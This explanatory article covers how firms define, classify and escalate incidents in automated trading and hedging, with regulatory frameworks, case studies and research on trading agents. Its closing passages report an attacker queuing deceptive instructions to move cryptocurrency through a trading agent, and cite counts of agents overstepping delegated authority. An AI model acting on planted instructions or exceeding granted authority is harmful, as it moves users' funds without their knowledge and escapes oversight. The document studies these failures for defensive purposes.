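# Incident classification and escalation to human reviewers in automated trading and hedging

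## How automated trading and hedging systems work, and who oversees them

In automated trading, software buys and sells shares, bonds, currencies or derivatives, and sets at least one element of each trade, such as its timing, price or quantity, without a person choosing it. Automated hedging uses the same kind of software to offset a risk the firm already carries. Both are ordinary practice. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which promotes common supervision across the EU, described professional trading without algorithms as an exception in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

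Automated trading and hedging software can build up a large unwanted position within minutes, faster than a person watching a screen can follow. Firms therefore try to decide in advance which departures from plan count as incidents, how serious each one is, which should stop trading automatically and which should go to a person. These decisions depend a good deal on where a fault arises between the trading idea and the entry in the firm's books.

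### The path of an order

Suppose a fund manager's software rates a company's shares as cheap and recommends that the fund buy 60,000 of them. This output is the signal. Staff can check whether the prices behind it are current, whether a data feed has frozen, and whether a news item came from a reliable source. Where relevant, ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have safeguards such as warnings about old data feeds.

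The signal becomes a parent order, which is the full instruction, for example to buy 60,000 shares at no more than $41 before the market closes. The firm can then check the order against the fund's cash, existing holding and limits. Sending the whole order at once would push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits it into child orders, say 120 of 500 shares each, and spreads them over the day.

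When an algorithm slices a large order into child orders, a limit on the size of each order can miss an excessive total. Suppose a firm caps any single order at 10,000 shares, and a fault means the execution algorithm stops tracking how many shares it has already bought. At ten child orders a second, it would order 300,000 shares in a minute, five times the instruction, and every order would pass the cap. ESMA therefore does not accept limits on child orders alone. Firms should apply limits to the parent order, each child order and the running total.

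Each child order then goes through pre-trade controls, automatic checks on price, size and frequency that it must pass before reaching the market. A hard block rejects an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block holds the order until a person confirms or withdraws it. The controls don't check the reason for the trade, so they treat an order for 500 shares at the market price the same way whether the signal behind it was sound or came from a feed that froze an hour earlier.

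Exchanges run their own checks, but ESMA tells firms not to rely on those alone. When the exchange matches the order with a seller, the trade executes and the firm receives a confirmation. It can then compare the price with the prevailing market and the quantity with what it sent. Mistakes are hard to undo after execution. Some venues will cancel, or "bust", an erroneous trade, but their procedures differ. The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of financial supervisors from ten countries and the EU, warned in its *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015) that a firm's exposure in such circumstances can be significant. For instance, if a purchase is cancelled, the firm may be left with a matching sale that still stands.

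Reconciliation comes last. The firm compares its own books with the records of the exchange, the broker and the clearing house (the body that stands between buyer and seller until the trade settles). This can reveal a trade that the firm never booked, or booked twice. However, the Senior Supervisors Group singled out the risk that an unintended position may grow all day before end-of-day processes detect it. The group's remedy was "defence in depth", an idea from information security in which several different controls cover the generation, handling and execution of orders, so that a fault one control misses has a fair chance of being caught by another.

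### Hedging a sold option

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. The bank that sells the option loses money when the share price rises, and it can offset that loss by owning some of the shares. The number it needs depends on delta, which is how much the option's value changes when the share price changes by one unit.

A bank that has sold call options on 1,000,000 shares with a delta of 0.50 can hedge by holding 500,000 shares. If the share price rises by $1, the options gain about $0.50 per share, so the bank's obligation grows by about $500,000. The shares it holds gain the same amount, which offsets the increase.

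The balance does not last, because delta itself moves. It climbs towards 1 as the share rises and the buyer becomes more likely to use the option, and it sinks towards 0 as the share falls. The calculation is simple:

shares to hold = shares under option × delta

If delta rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the bank must own 600,000 shares, so it buys 100,000. If delta instead falls to 0.42, it sells 80,000. Trading after every small price change would cost too much, so a bank may set a tolerance. For example, it may trade only when its holding differs from the required number of shares by more than 10,000, which here means a move of 0.01 in delta.

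A pricing model has to compute delta from the share price, the time left on the option, interest rates and an estimate of volatility, meaning how widely the price is likely to swing. A bad volatility estimate might yield a delta of 0.55 where 0.50 was right. The bank would then buy 50,000 shares it does not need, and because the orders would be small and fairly priced, they would pass every pre-trade control. A reversed sign does more damage. If delta rises to 0.60 and the program sells 100,000 shares when it should have bought them, the bank holds 400,000 shares when it needs 600,000, and each further $1 rise in the share price costs it about $200,000.

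An automated trading system can also create risk by failing to act. A fund that stops buying a cheap share mostly misses an opportunity, but a bank whose hedging software stops while delta is moving takes on more exposure with every price change. The Senior Supervisors Group's list of operational risks in algorithmic trading includes a strategy failing to keep exposure within its threshold in volatile markets, or failing to return to a permitted position. A hedging system can fail in either way even if none of its orders looks wrong.

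### When the law calls trading algorithmic

The EU's main law on investment services, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. A firm could seemingly avoid the rules by requiring a trader to approve each order before it is sent, then arguing that this counts as human intervention.

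ESMA rejected that argument in February 2026. The approval does not change the fact that an algorithm determined part of the order, and determining one parameter is enough to meet the definition. That parameter may be whether to start the order, its timing, price or quantity, or how it is handled after submission. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a venue, confirms them or processes completed trades. It also excludes a program that only points out an opportunity to a trader, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.

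On this reading, the bank's hedging software is clearly covered, because automated adjustment of exposures is one of the activities ESMA lists. A system that drafts "buy 5,000 shares at $41" for a trader to approve is also covered. A system that writes a research note is not covered if the trader then chooses every element of the order and executes it by hand. The briefing is non-binding, and a firm could still contest this reading. But national supervisors have the briefing as guidance, so a firm that adds an approver should still expect the duties of testing, limits and monitoring to apply.

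### Fixed rules, statistical models and trading agents

The type of software that set the parameter matters a great deal to anyone investigating a fault, although the legal definition does not distinguish between types.

Some systems follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as trading whenever the hedge is more than 10,000 shares from its target. The same inputs produce the same order, so an investigator can replay the event and trace it to a line of code, a setting or a bad input.

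Trained statistical models make predictions from patterns learned from past data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A typical model predicts a share's return over the next few minutes, and other software trades on the prediction. The patterns can stop holding when markets change. ESMA says firms should consider testing a model again after changes such as retraining, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a materially different model that nobody has tested.

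The newest kind is the trading agent, which is built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. It reads information, reasons in text and proposes or places orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores past experience, reasons about a decision, trades, and adjusts to the result. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that in recent designs several agents share the work as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Unlike earlier systems, trading agents can buy or sell directly in response to ordinary prose, such as a headline. They also produce written reasons for what they do, which could help investigators, but Xia and colleagues caution that making those reasons match the actual trades takes reliable data and structured decision logs.

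Xia and colleagues gathered 185 studies of trading agents up to the end of September 2026. Of these, 80 tested a system that issued trades and was then exposed to their consequences, mostly outside live markets. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs, so many of the published returns are a poor guide to trading with real money.

A single order may depend on more than one kind of software. ESMA has observed firms where neural networks or generative AI produce the trading signal and a conventional algorithm turns it into orders, often without human intervention. An error in the signal may then become visible only in the orders.

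### How far trading agents are in use

Retail investors have been the first to adopt AI trading agents. On September 29, Robinhood (2026), a US broker for individual investors, announced that customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents since May. The agents can access only the money in those accounts. That day, the company also unveiled a version for its own app, in which customers must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off.

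The agent accounts are still a small part of the broker's business. The Information, a technology news outlet, put the broker's customer base at 27.7 million in the summer, so roughly one customer in 185 has an agent account. These accounts held just over $250 million of the almost $400 billion on the platform in late October, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06 per cent of the assets.

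Institutions are more cautious. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) describes a survey published in October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance. It found that 86 per cent of firms had adopted AI, but few used it for autonomous trading or execution. Citing the Financial Times's coverage of the survey, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that 80 per cent of respondents had deployed AI agents of some sort, 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they were reporting on themselves, so the exact percentages are less reliable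 than the wide gap between deploying agents and giving them a high degree of autonomy.

### Who oversees the system

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires broker-dealers with access to a market to maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures for that access. Its EU counterpart, RTS 6, is a technical standard that details MiFID II's requirements for firms engaged in algorithmic trading, including governance, testing, pre-trade controls and real-time monitoring. Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II deals specifically with AI, but ESMA wants supervisors to look at how firms cover it in the annual self-assessment that RTS 6 requires.

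Firms usually divide responsibility among three lines of defence. The first is the business itself, which includes the traders, desk heads and developers who build and run the system and answer for its results. The second is risk management and compliance, which help set the limits, monitor whether the business keeps to them and challenge it when it does not. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the first two are doing their work. At the bank in the example, an options trader would watch the hedge through the day, a risk manager would monitor the gap between the shares held and the shares needed, and an auditor might ask months later who had approved the tolerance of 10,000 shares and on what evidence.

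The second line is of little use if it reports to the first. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. ESMA interprets "independent" strictly, excluding the head of a trading desk, who is too close to the desk's traders, and the IT department, which lacks the powers and tools to challenge them. The Senior Supervisors Group went further, saying that risk managers who think an exposure is too large should be able to delay or refuse the activity until senior management has considered it. It also advised firms to weigh the risks of letting traders develop their own algorithms, or letting developers test their own code and release it into live trading.

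The lines of defence work at different speeds. Traders and risk staff can intervene while an incident is under way. Auditors mostly review it afterwards, when they may find, for example, that a limit has been too loose for months. The risk function leads the annual self-assessment under RTS 6, internal audit reviews the result where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it.

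Outside suppliers complicate all three lines. In the British survey, as 凤凰网 reported it, third parties provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. An investment firm that trades with a bought-in algorithm is still fully responsible for it by law, and ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

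## What counts as an incident

Traders, risk managers and auditors all rely on the firm's record of what went wrong, so someone has to decide what belongs in it. Staff may never learn of a fault that happened to lose no money if the firm logs only losses, but they may stop reading the log if it includes every rejected order.

### Three sets of definitions

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, defined operational risk so that banks would hold enough capital against failures in their own operations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the information and communication technology (ICT) that financial firms depend on. The OECD published its definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard in 2024 so that governments could count harms from AI the same way in every sector.

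| Term | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Basel operational risk event | Internal processes, people or systems fail or prove inadequate, or an external event intervenes | Financial loss to the bank |
| DORA ICT-related incident | An unplanned event, or a series of linked events, compromises the security of network and information systems | Damage to data or to the firm's services |
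| OECD AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |
| OECD AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident | None yet |

The Basel definition covers a broad range of causes, from a clerk's typing error to a failed server. It excludes strategic risk, so a bank cannot classify a loss as operational when a sound trading strategy turns out badly. Its weakness as a basis for an incident log is its focus on loss. The committee's 2021 principles on operational risk partly address this by describing a bank's event data as typically including near misses.

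In DORA's definition, "security" covers accidents as well as hacking, so a botched software update that corrupts price data can qualify as an incident. A model's bad predictions from good data probably do not. When the bank in the earlier example bought 50,000 unnecessary shares because of a poor volatility estimate, its data were intact and its systems were running. The purchase would therefore be hard to call an incident under DORA, although it would be an operational risk event under the Basel definition if it lost money.

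DORA also doesn't clearly cover trading losses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets out how firms classify incidents under the act, lists the costs that make up an incident's economic impact, including stolen assets, replacement equipment, overtime, compensation to customers, legal advice and forgone revenue. The list has no entry for a loss on shares the firm never meant to buy, which could easily be the largest cost when a trading algorithm malfunctions. A firm could still argue for counting that loss, because the regulation's preamble says the calculation should match the rules on banks' operational risk as closely as possible.

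Unlike the other two definitions, the OECD's definition of an incident does not require a failure, only that the use of an AI system leads to harm. However, the OECD reserves the term "AI system" for software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, so a hedging program that follows fixed rules would probably not qualify. A trading loss would also have to count as harm to property. The concept of a hazard is more useful for a firm's log because staff can record a hazard before anyone has lost anything.

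### Losses, breaches, defects and near misses

Many trading losses are not incidents. If a fund buys 60,000 shares at $41 and the price falls to $38, it loses $180,000. The loss is part of the risk the fund chose to take, provided that the signal and the order were sound. If the signal came from a frozen price feed, the loss is the result of an incident. Staff cannot distinguish the two cases by the size of the loss, so they have to trace the order back to its inputs.

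A limit breach is not necessarily an incident. The bank that sold call options on 1,000,000 shares tolerates a gap of 10,000 between the shares it holds and the shares it needs. News of a takeover might lift delta from 0.50 to 0.56 overnight, leaving the bank 60,000 shares short when the market opens. This breach is an incident if the software stalls and the gap stays open, but not if the software starts buying at once, as designed.

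An incident can also occur without a breach. A wrong delta produces a wrong hedge target, so the system reports a gap of zero after the bank buys its 50,000 unnecessary shares.

A software defect can sit in a program for years without affecting a trade, as obsolete code did at the US broker Knight Capital before a faulty update activated it in 2012. Developers can track defects separately, but a defect belongs in the incident log once it affects a live order or a control stops it from doing so.

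The second situation is a near miss, an incident that a control or chance stopped before it caused harm. For example, a program with a reversed sign might try to sell 100,000 shares that it should have bought, and a position check might reject the order. Or a data feed might freeze for ten minutes while the price barely moves, in which case only luck prevents a loss.

### A sale that followed its instructions

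On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consultancy Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back within four minutes, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016).

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated and released their findings in September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote their account at length in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The value of these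 contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The press later identified the group as Waddell & Reed.

The group used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the target would be 2,700. If anxious traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts among themselves, the target would rise to 5,400, even though there might be no more genuine buyers than before. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., when the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

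The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), replied the next day that the orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. aiCIO reported that the research firm Nanex, using data Waddell & Reed had supplied in the hope of clearing its name, also concluded that most of the selling came after the crash. This timing does not contradict the joint report. If the seller had sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, it had 40,000 left, or 53 per cent. The dispute is about how much damage the first 35,000 did.

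People also disagreed about what the algorithm had been doing. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that it belonged to the group's broker, Barclays Capital, and that people close to the trade said it had handled much larger orders without trouble. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, said the trading data showed that it took price into account, and blamed firms that rapidly resold the contracts. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed the seller and the broker and was confident in its description.

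According to later research, the sale probably contributed to the crash but was not enough to cause it alone. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used a general model of how large trades move prices to estimate that a sale of this size should have lowered the market by 0.61 per cent. The market actually fell by 5.12 per cent, and they suggest that the unusual speed of the selling may have magnified its effect. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell, but the short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, found suggestive evidence that traders had stopped evening out prices between markets, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one market.

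Aldrich and colleagues judged the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They thought it highly unlikely that a London trader's fake sell orders had caused the crash, although the US government had alleged this. They also found that some reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund reached the market up to 90 seconds late, but could not tell whether the delays were a cause or a symptom of the crash. Researchers cannot rerun the afternoon without the sale or see the code of the other algorithms involved. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

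A firm in the seller's position should log such a sale as an incident without first settling these arguments. Even if the algorithm followed its instruction exactly, the instruction was meant to hedge a portfolio at a reasonable cost, and selling into a market with hardly any buyers did not do that. If only software that disobeyed its settings counted as an incident, a firm could avoid recording incidents by writing careless settings.

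None of the three sets of definitions fits the sale well. It compromised no computer system, so DORA would not cover it. A bank could classify it as a Basel event if the bank lost money and accepted that an order without a price limit was an inadequate process. The OECD's wording covers harmful use without malfunction, but a rule to sell 9 per cent of volume is hardly AI. The log entry need only record that the firm ran a large order with no price limit through a collapsing market and that nobody stopped it. It should not list the order as the cause of the collapse.

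### Altered models at Two Sigma

No single order stood out as wrong at Two Sigma, a US hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion in assets. In January 2025 the SEC fined the firm $90 million over weaknesses that its employees had recognised by March 2019. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* explains that the firm kept the code of its live models in a secure file that only engineers could update. As the models grew, researchers began to store larger sets of parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, in a separate database. Researchers and various other staff could change these parameters without approval, and the firm took more than four years to fix the problem.

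The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 a model developer, Jian Wu, secretly altered at least fourteen models so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm that their forecasts were unique. Wu received millions of dollars in extra pay as a result, according to the complaint. Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day in September 2025.

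A copied forecast can cause harm even if the forecast itself is good. If a system combines ten forecasts that it treats as independent, and one is a copy of another, the system counts the same forecast twice and may take too large a position on it. Each resulting order can be normal in price and size, and so pass pre-trade controls. According to the SEC, Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from its intended strategies. The changes helped some clients and cost others at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

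A firm in this position needs two log entries, one for the hazard and one for the incident. The open database was a hazard from March 2019 at the latest, and an entry then could have recorded who was responsible for closing it and by when. The first alleged change to the models came more than two and a half years later. The alteration was an incident from that first change, long before anyone had worked out who had lost what. DORA does not apply to the case, but its classification rules treat unauthorised changes that make data inaccurate as a loss of integrity.

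A log based on the firm's own losses would have done worse. The harm fell on clients, so it might not have appeared in the firm's accounts until the firm decided to repay them. And if a log had added up results across all clients, the gains of some would have hidden the losses of others.

### An error that makes money

The bank whose program had a reversed sign shows why a firm should log accidental gains. The fault left the bank 200,000 shares short of its hedge, so it loses about $200,000 if the share price rises by $1. If the price falls by $1, the bank gains about $200,000, because the options it sold fall in value by more than its shares do. The fault and the unintended exposure of 200,000 shares are the same in both cases.

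Under the Basel definition, only the losing day clearly counts. Yet an investigator would learn as much from the profitable day, without the firm losing money. The firm should therefore record the size of the unintended position along with the profit or loss, and should not offset gains against losses. If the program gains $200,000 on Monday and loses $200,000 on Tuesday, a manager who saw only the net result of zero would think nothing had happened.

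Staff have little reason to report errors that make money. A desk that has just made $200,000 may prefer to call it good trading, and a manager may not ask. The French bank Société Générale missed the warning in one trader's profits. It later reported that Jérôme Kerviel had made almost €1.5 billion from hidden, unauthorised trades by the end of 2007. In January 2008 the bank lost about €6.4 billion closing the next positions he took, which left a net loss of €4.9 billion after the earlier gains. This was deliberate concealment rather than a software fault, but the profits were also evidence of missing controls.

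If a profitable error occurs in a client's account, the gain may belong to the client rather than the firm, which is another reason to record it.

### An order that a control rejected

Most rejected orders are routine. For example, a trader types an extra zero, a hard block rejects the order, and the trader corrects it. The control worked, so the firm doesn't need to investigate. It should still record the rejection automatically, because one that looks trivial may later turn out to be one of fifty similar rejections.

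A rejected order should be logged as an incident when it points to a fault that could get past the control in another form. For example, a reversed sign in a program's code could make it try to sell 100,000 shares instead of buying them. A cap on the size of single orders would reject the order if it arrived whole, but the error would remain in the code, and the cap would not stop the same trade if an execution algorithm had already split it into child orders.

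An incident can also be a failure of the control itself. A hedging system might correctly try to buy 100,000 shares after delta rises to 0.60, but an outdated limit rejects the order. No bad trade reaches the market, yet the bank loses about $100,000 for every further $1 rise in the share price until someone notices. Classifying all rejected orders as harmless would miss this incident.

### A working definition

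An incident is an unplanned event in which the system, its inputs, its controls or its operators departed from what was intended, with actual or possible harm. This definition covers all four cases. The E-mini sale counts because "intended" refers to the purpose of the trade as well as the settings of the software. Two Sigma counts because "harm" includes harm to clients and to the market. Accidental gains and near misses count because possible harm is enough. The definition excludes ordinary market losses and limit breaches that the system corrects as designed.

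The definition is harder to apply to a trading agent than to a program with fixed rules. People can honestly disagree about whether a sale followed an instruction such as "reduce risk if the news is bad". The firm can reduce such disagreement by writing down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may trade and how large its positions may be.

Staff can decide whether harm was possible by asking what would have happened if the control had failed or the price had moved the other way. DORA's rules contain a similar test for cyber threats that have not yet done damage. A firm judges a threat's significance partly by how likely it would have been to cause a major incident if it had materialised.

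A broad definition of an incident gives firms a lot to sort. An asset manager that splits each of its 5,000 daily orders into 120 child orders sends 600,000 child orders a day. If controls reject one in a thousand, reviewing the 600 rejections at five minutes each would take 50 hours. Firms can reduce the load by having software record every rejection and group those with the same apparent cause, so that a reviewer opens one entry for a faulty setting rather than 600.

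A narrower definition would save this effort but lose information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents involving AI agents and excluded cases in which the agent had caused no failure or harm. This rule removed only 52 of their 950 candidates, largely because they drew on two public databases of cases that had already caused harm or controversy. Most near misses would never have been recorded there. The rule suits a study of how agents have failed the people who encounter them, but a trading firm that copied it would discard near misses it could use to prevent losses.

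Several small incidents can also count together as a major one. DORA's classification rules require most firms to check every month for incidents that have occurred at least twice in six months with the same apparent root cause, and to treat them as one major incident if together they meet the criteria. A firm can do this only if it logged the small incidents and their causes when they happened.

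Even a wide definition does not help with near misses that nobody notices. A price feed that freezes and recovers between two trades may trigger no rejection and cause no loss. The firm will find the freeze only if it was checking how old the prices were.

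## Classifying incidents by cause and by where they began

An incident log is most useful when staff can find the entries that share a cause. If one analyst records a frozen price feed as a "data problem" and another records the next freeze as a "system fault", nobody may notice that the same feed has failed twice. Banks have shared a set of categories for operational losses for about twenty years, but these are often too broad to show what needs repair.

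### The seven Basel event types

The Basel Committee divides operational losses into seven types, which the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, its host) publishes with examples of each.

| Event type | What it covers | Example from automated trading |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud or theft involving at least one insider | A developer secretly alters a model to earn more pay |
| External fraud | Fraud, theft or hacking by outsiders | An attacker steals money through a trading agent |
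| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, and discrimination | A firm unlawfully dismisses a developer who reported a fault |
| Clients, products and business practices | Breaches of duty to clients, improper market practices and flawed products | An algorithm manipulates a share price |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters and similar events | A flood destroys a data centre |
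| Business disruption and system failures | Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | A hedging program crashes |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions, and problems with trading partners or suppliers | A trader types an extra zero |

Most failures of trading software belong to the last two types, system failures and errors in processing transactions, because the other five require a fraud, a dispute with an employee, a breach of duty to clients or the market, or physical damage.

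Suppose the bank from the earlier example loses money on four days because of problems with its hedging program. On Monday the server crashes, and on Tuesday the price feed freezes. On Wednesday an outdated limit rejects a correct order. On Thursday a reversed sign makes the program sell shares it should have bought. The bank needs a backup server, an alarm for old prices, a person responsible for updating limits, and a code fix with better tests. All four losses fall under the same two types, system failures and execution, and the boundary between them is unclear. The reversed sign could count as "software", which the committee lists under system failures, or as "model / system misoperation", which it lists under execution.

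A flawed volatility formula might belong to neither, because the committee lists "model errors" under clients, products and business practices, next to product defects. One hedging model could therefore produce losses of three types, depending on how it went wrong and who classified the loss.

Banks must also describe what caused each loss, in more detail for larger losses, and they may leave out losses below €20,000. The records therefore contain the least information about small losses, even though the same line of code can lose $5,000 one day and $5 million the next. The committee's requirement to record dates is more helpful for repairs. A bank must record when it discovered an event and, if known, when the event began. The gap between the two dates shows how long the bank's controls missed the fault.

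### Finer categories for bank losses

In *Developing an industry risk taxonomy* (2018), ORX, an association of financial firms that share data on their losses, reported that 90 per cent of the 44 large companies it surveyed used categories beyond the Basel types. ORX's own list from that year had separate categories for models, data management, technology and transaction processing.

ORX has since built a newer taxonomy into the loss data that its members share. ORX's *The power of a common language* explains that one part classifies the event and the other classifies its causes and impacts. ORX sells the full taxonomy, so its praise for the results deserves some caution, but separating events from causes is sensible. For example, a frozen price feed is an event that may be caused by a supplier's outage, a botched software update or an unpaid bill, and each cause needs a different fix.

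In May 2026 the European Commission also adopted a finer scheme, a regulation for larger banks that keeps the seven Basel types but divides them into 26 categories. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026), gives September 23 as the date it entered into force. A bank must assign each loss to one type and one category, choosing the most relevant if several fit. It then adds every flag that applies, such as "third-party risk" for a loss involving a supplier.

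Five of the categories matter most for trading software. A wrong formula or assumption falls under "model methodology", whose description mentions AI. A correct model that someone coded wrongly or used in the wrong setting falls under "model implementation and use". Badly maintained data, crashed applications and mistyped orders each have their own category. The bank's four bad days would now fall into at least three categories, and to classify the reversed sign, the bank would have to determine whether the mistake was in the formula or in the code.

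Some of the rules on flags make it harder to investigate faults. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) bars banks from applying the "model risk" flag to system failures. If a pricing model's software crashes and leaves a hedge open, a later search for model-related losses will miss the resulting loss. The annex also requires a flag for legal risk from misconduct on every loss from model methodology, even if the only mistake was a wrong formula in the bank's own hedge. The scheme covers only losses, and banks exclude any they fully recover within five working days.

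### Twenty faults in one trading agent

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026), a paper written with Meng Li, gives more detailed evidence from a much smaller operation. It catalogues faults in a trading agent, also called AllPath, that Zhang operates. The agent has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses real market prices but no real money. A second account mirrors Zhang's actual holdings but never sends orders.

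Each strategy in AllPath is a text file containing the reason for holding a share, the rules for buying and selling it, an authorisation level and a status, such as draft or active. A conventional program called the sentinel checks the rules of active strategies against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes during trading hours. When the price meets a rule's condition, the sentinel notifies Zhang, queues an order for approval or places the order itself, depending on the authorisation level. Every order must also stay within fixed limits, including a cap on its value and on the number of trades per day.

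The agents around the sentinel use language models. A chat agent answers Zhang's questions and can propose orders. Another reviews the day's trading each night and can propose new rules, but it cannot change a strategy's authorisation or status. Zhang approved or rejected these rule proposals for two and a half weeks, then let them take effect automatically for five weeks.

The catalogue lists twenty defects and incidents. Six arose in live operation, and an independent reviewer found thirteen before release by trying attacks on each change to the software. For example, one defect would have let the same order execute twice. The remaining entry is the design decision to ban the agent from changing its own authorisation. Zhang included it because it closed a gap the reviewer had identified.

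#### Strategies that nobody was monitoring

All four of AllPath's live strategies were once in draft status for days. The sentinel ignores drafts, so it was not checking their stop-losses, which are rules that sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Every page of the interface showed the strategies as normal.

The sentinel was working as designed, and a test of its code would have passed. The fault was that Zhang could not see that the protection was off. AllPath now shows a permanent "not monitored" badge on any such strategy, along with the time of the sentinel's last check.

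#### A submission time shown as a fill time

AllPath submitted an order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the US market closed. The order was filled when trading resumed, at 09:34 on Tuesday, but the interface showed the Monday time as the fill time. For 17 hours, Zhang was wrong about when the trade happened.

The order was sound, and the account ended up with the right position, but a wrong fill time can still lead to a bad decision. For instance, an operator who believes a purchase has gone through may hedge shares the account does not yet own. Zhang's remedy was to give submission and fill separate columns and labels everywhere, including in the instructions and memory the agents read.

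#### A reply without an order number

In the third case, AllPath sent option orders while the market was closed. The broker's server replied with the standard web code for a successful request, but the reply contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although the trades never existed.

The error also disabled five rules. Each rule could fire only once before someone reset it by hand, so the system treated all five as used and would not have tried them again. Zhang noticed the problem while reading the journal. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

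In each of these incidents, what the system displayed or recorded differed from what was happening in the market, and none involved a language model making a bad trade. This is a good reason to list the operator's screen and the broker connection as possible origins. Zhang points out that a backtest, which runs a strategy on past prices, would not have revealed any of the six incidents from live operation.

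The catalogue is limited as a classification because it has no field for cause, so a reader cannot easily count how many faults began at the broker. Each entry gives only a description, who or what caught the fault, and a design rule for preventing it. The catalogue also leaves out a serious defect that the paper describes elsewhere. One strategy capped a position at "12", meaning 12 per cent, but the program measured positions as fractions, so the cap was 1,200 per cent and could never take effect. The nightly review found the error, and Zhang approved the correction.

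The evidence comes from one system with one operator, who also wrote up the incidents. It shows what kinds of faults can occur but is little help in estimating how common they are in firms with several traders and a separate risk department.

### Failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues drew a much larger collection of 695 incidents, involving AI agents of all kinds, from 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched for names of agent products, an "agentic" tag and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles, then read the linked reports.

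Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had a list of twelve failure modes across three stages.

| Stage | Failure modes, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role (88), unclear provenance (224), limited visibility (38), insufficient control (81), boundary violation (261) |
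| When wrong | Failure goes undetected (152), no timely intervention (60), intervention or handoff failure (42), no effective repair (42) |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift (56), overextension of delegated authority (44), unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency (54) |

An incident can have several modes, with an average of about 1.6. The researchers also recorded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part at each step and high if the agent acted on its own between points of human involvement. All twelve modes appeared at both levels, but 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" involved high autonomy.

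In one of the incidents, an attacker reached a trading agent's dashboard and queued deceptive instructions to move funds. Nobody saw the instructions until 55.5 ether (about $106,200 in cryptocurrency) had left the wallet. Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate limited visibility, meaning that users could not tell what the agent was doing or about to do.

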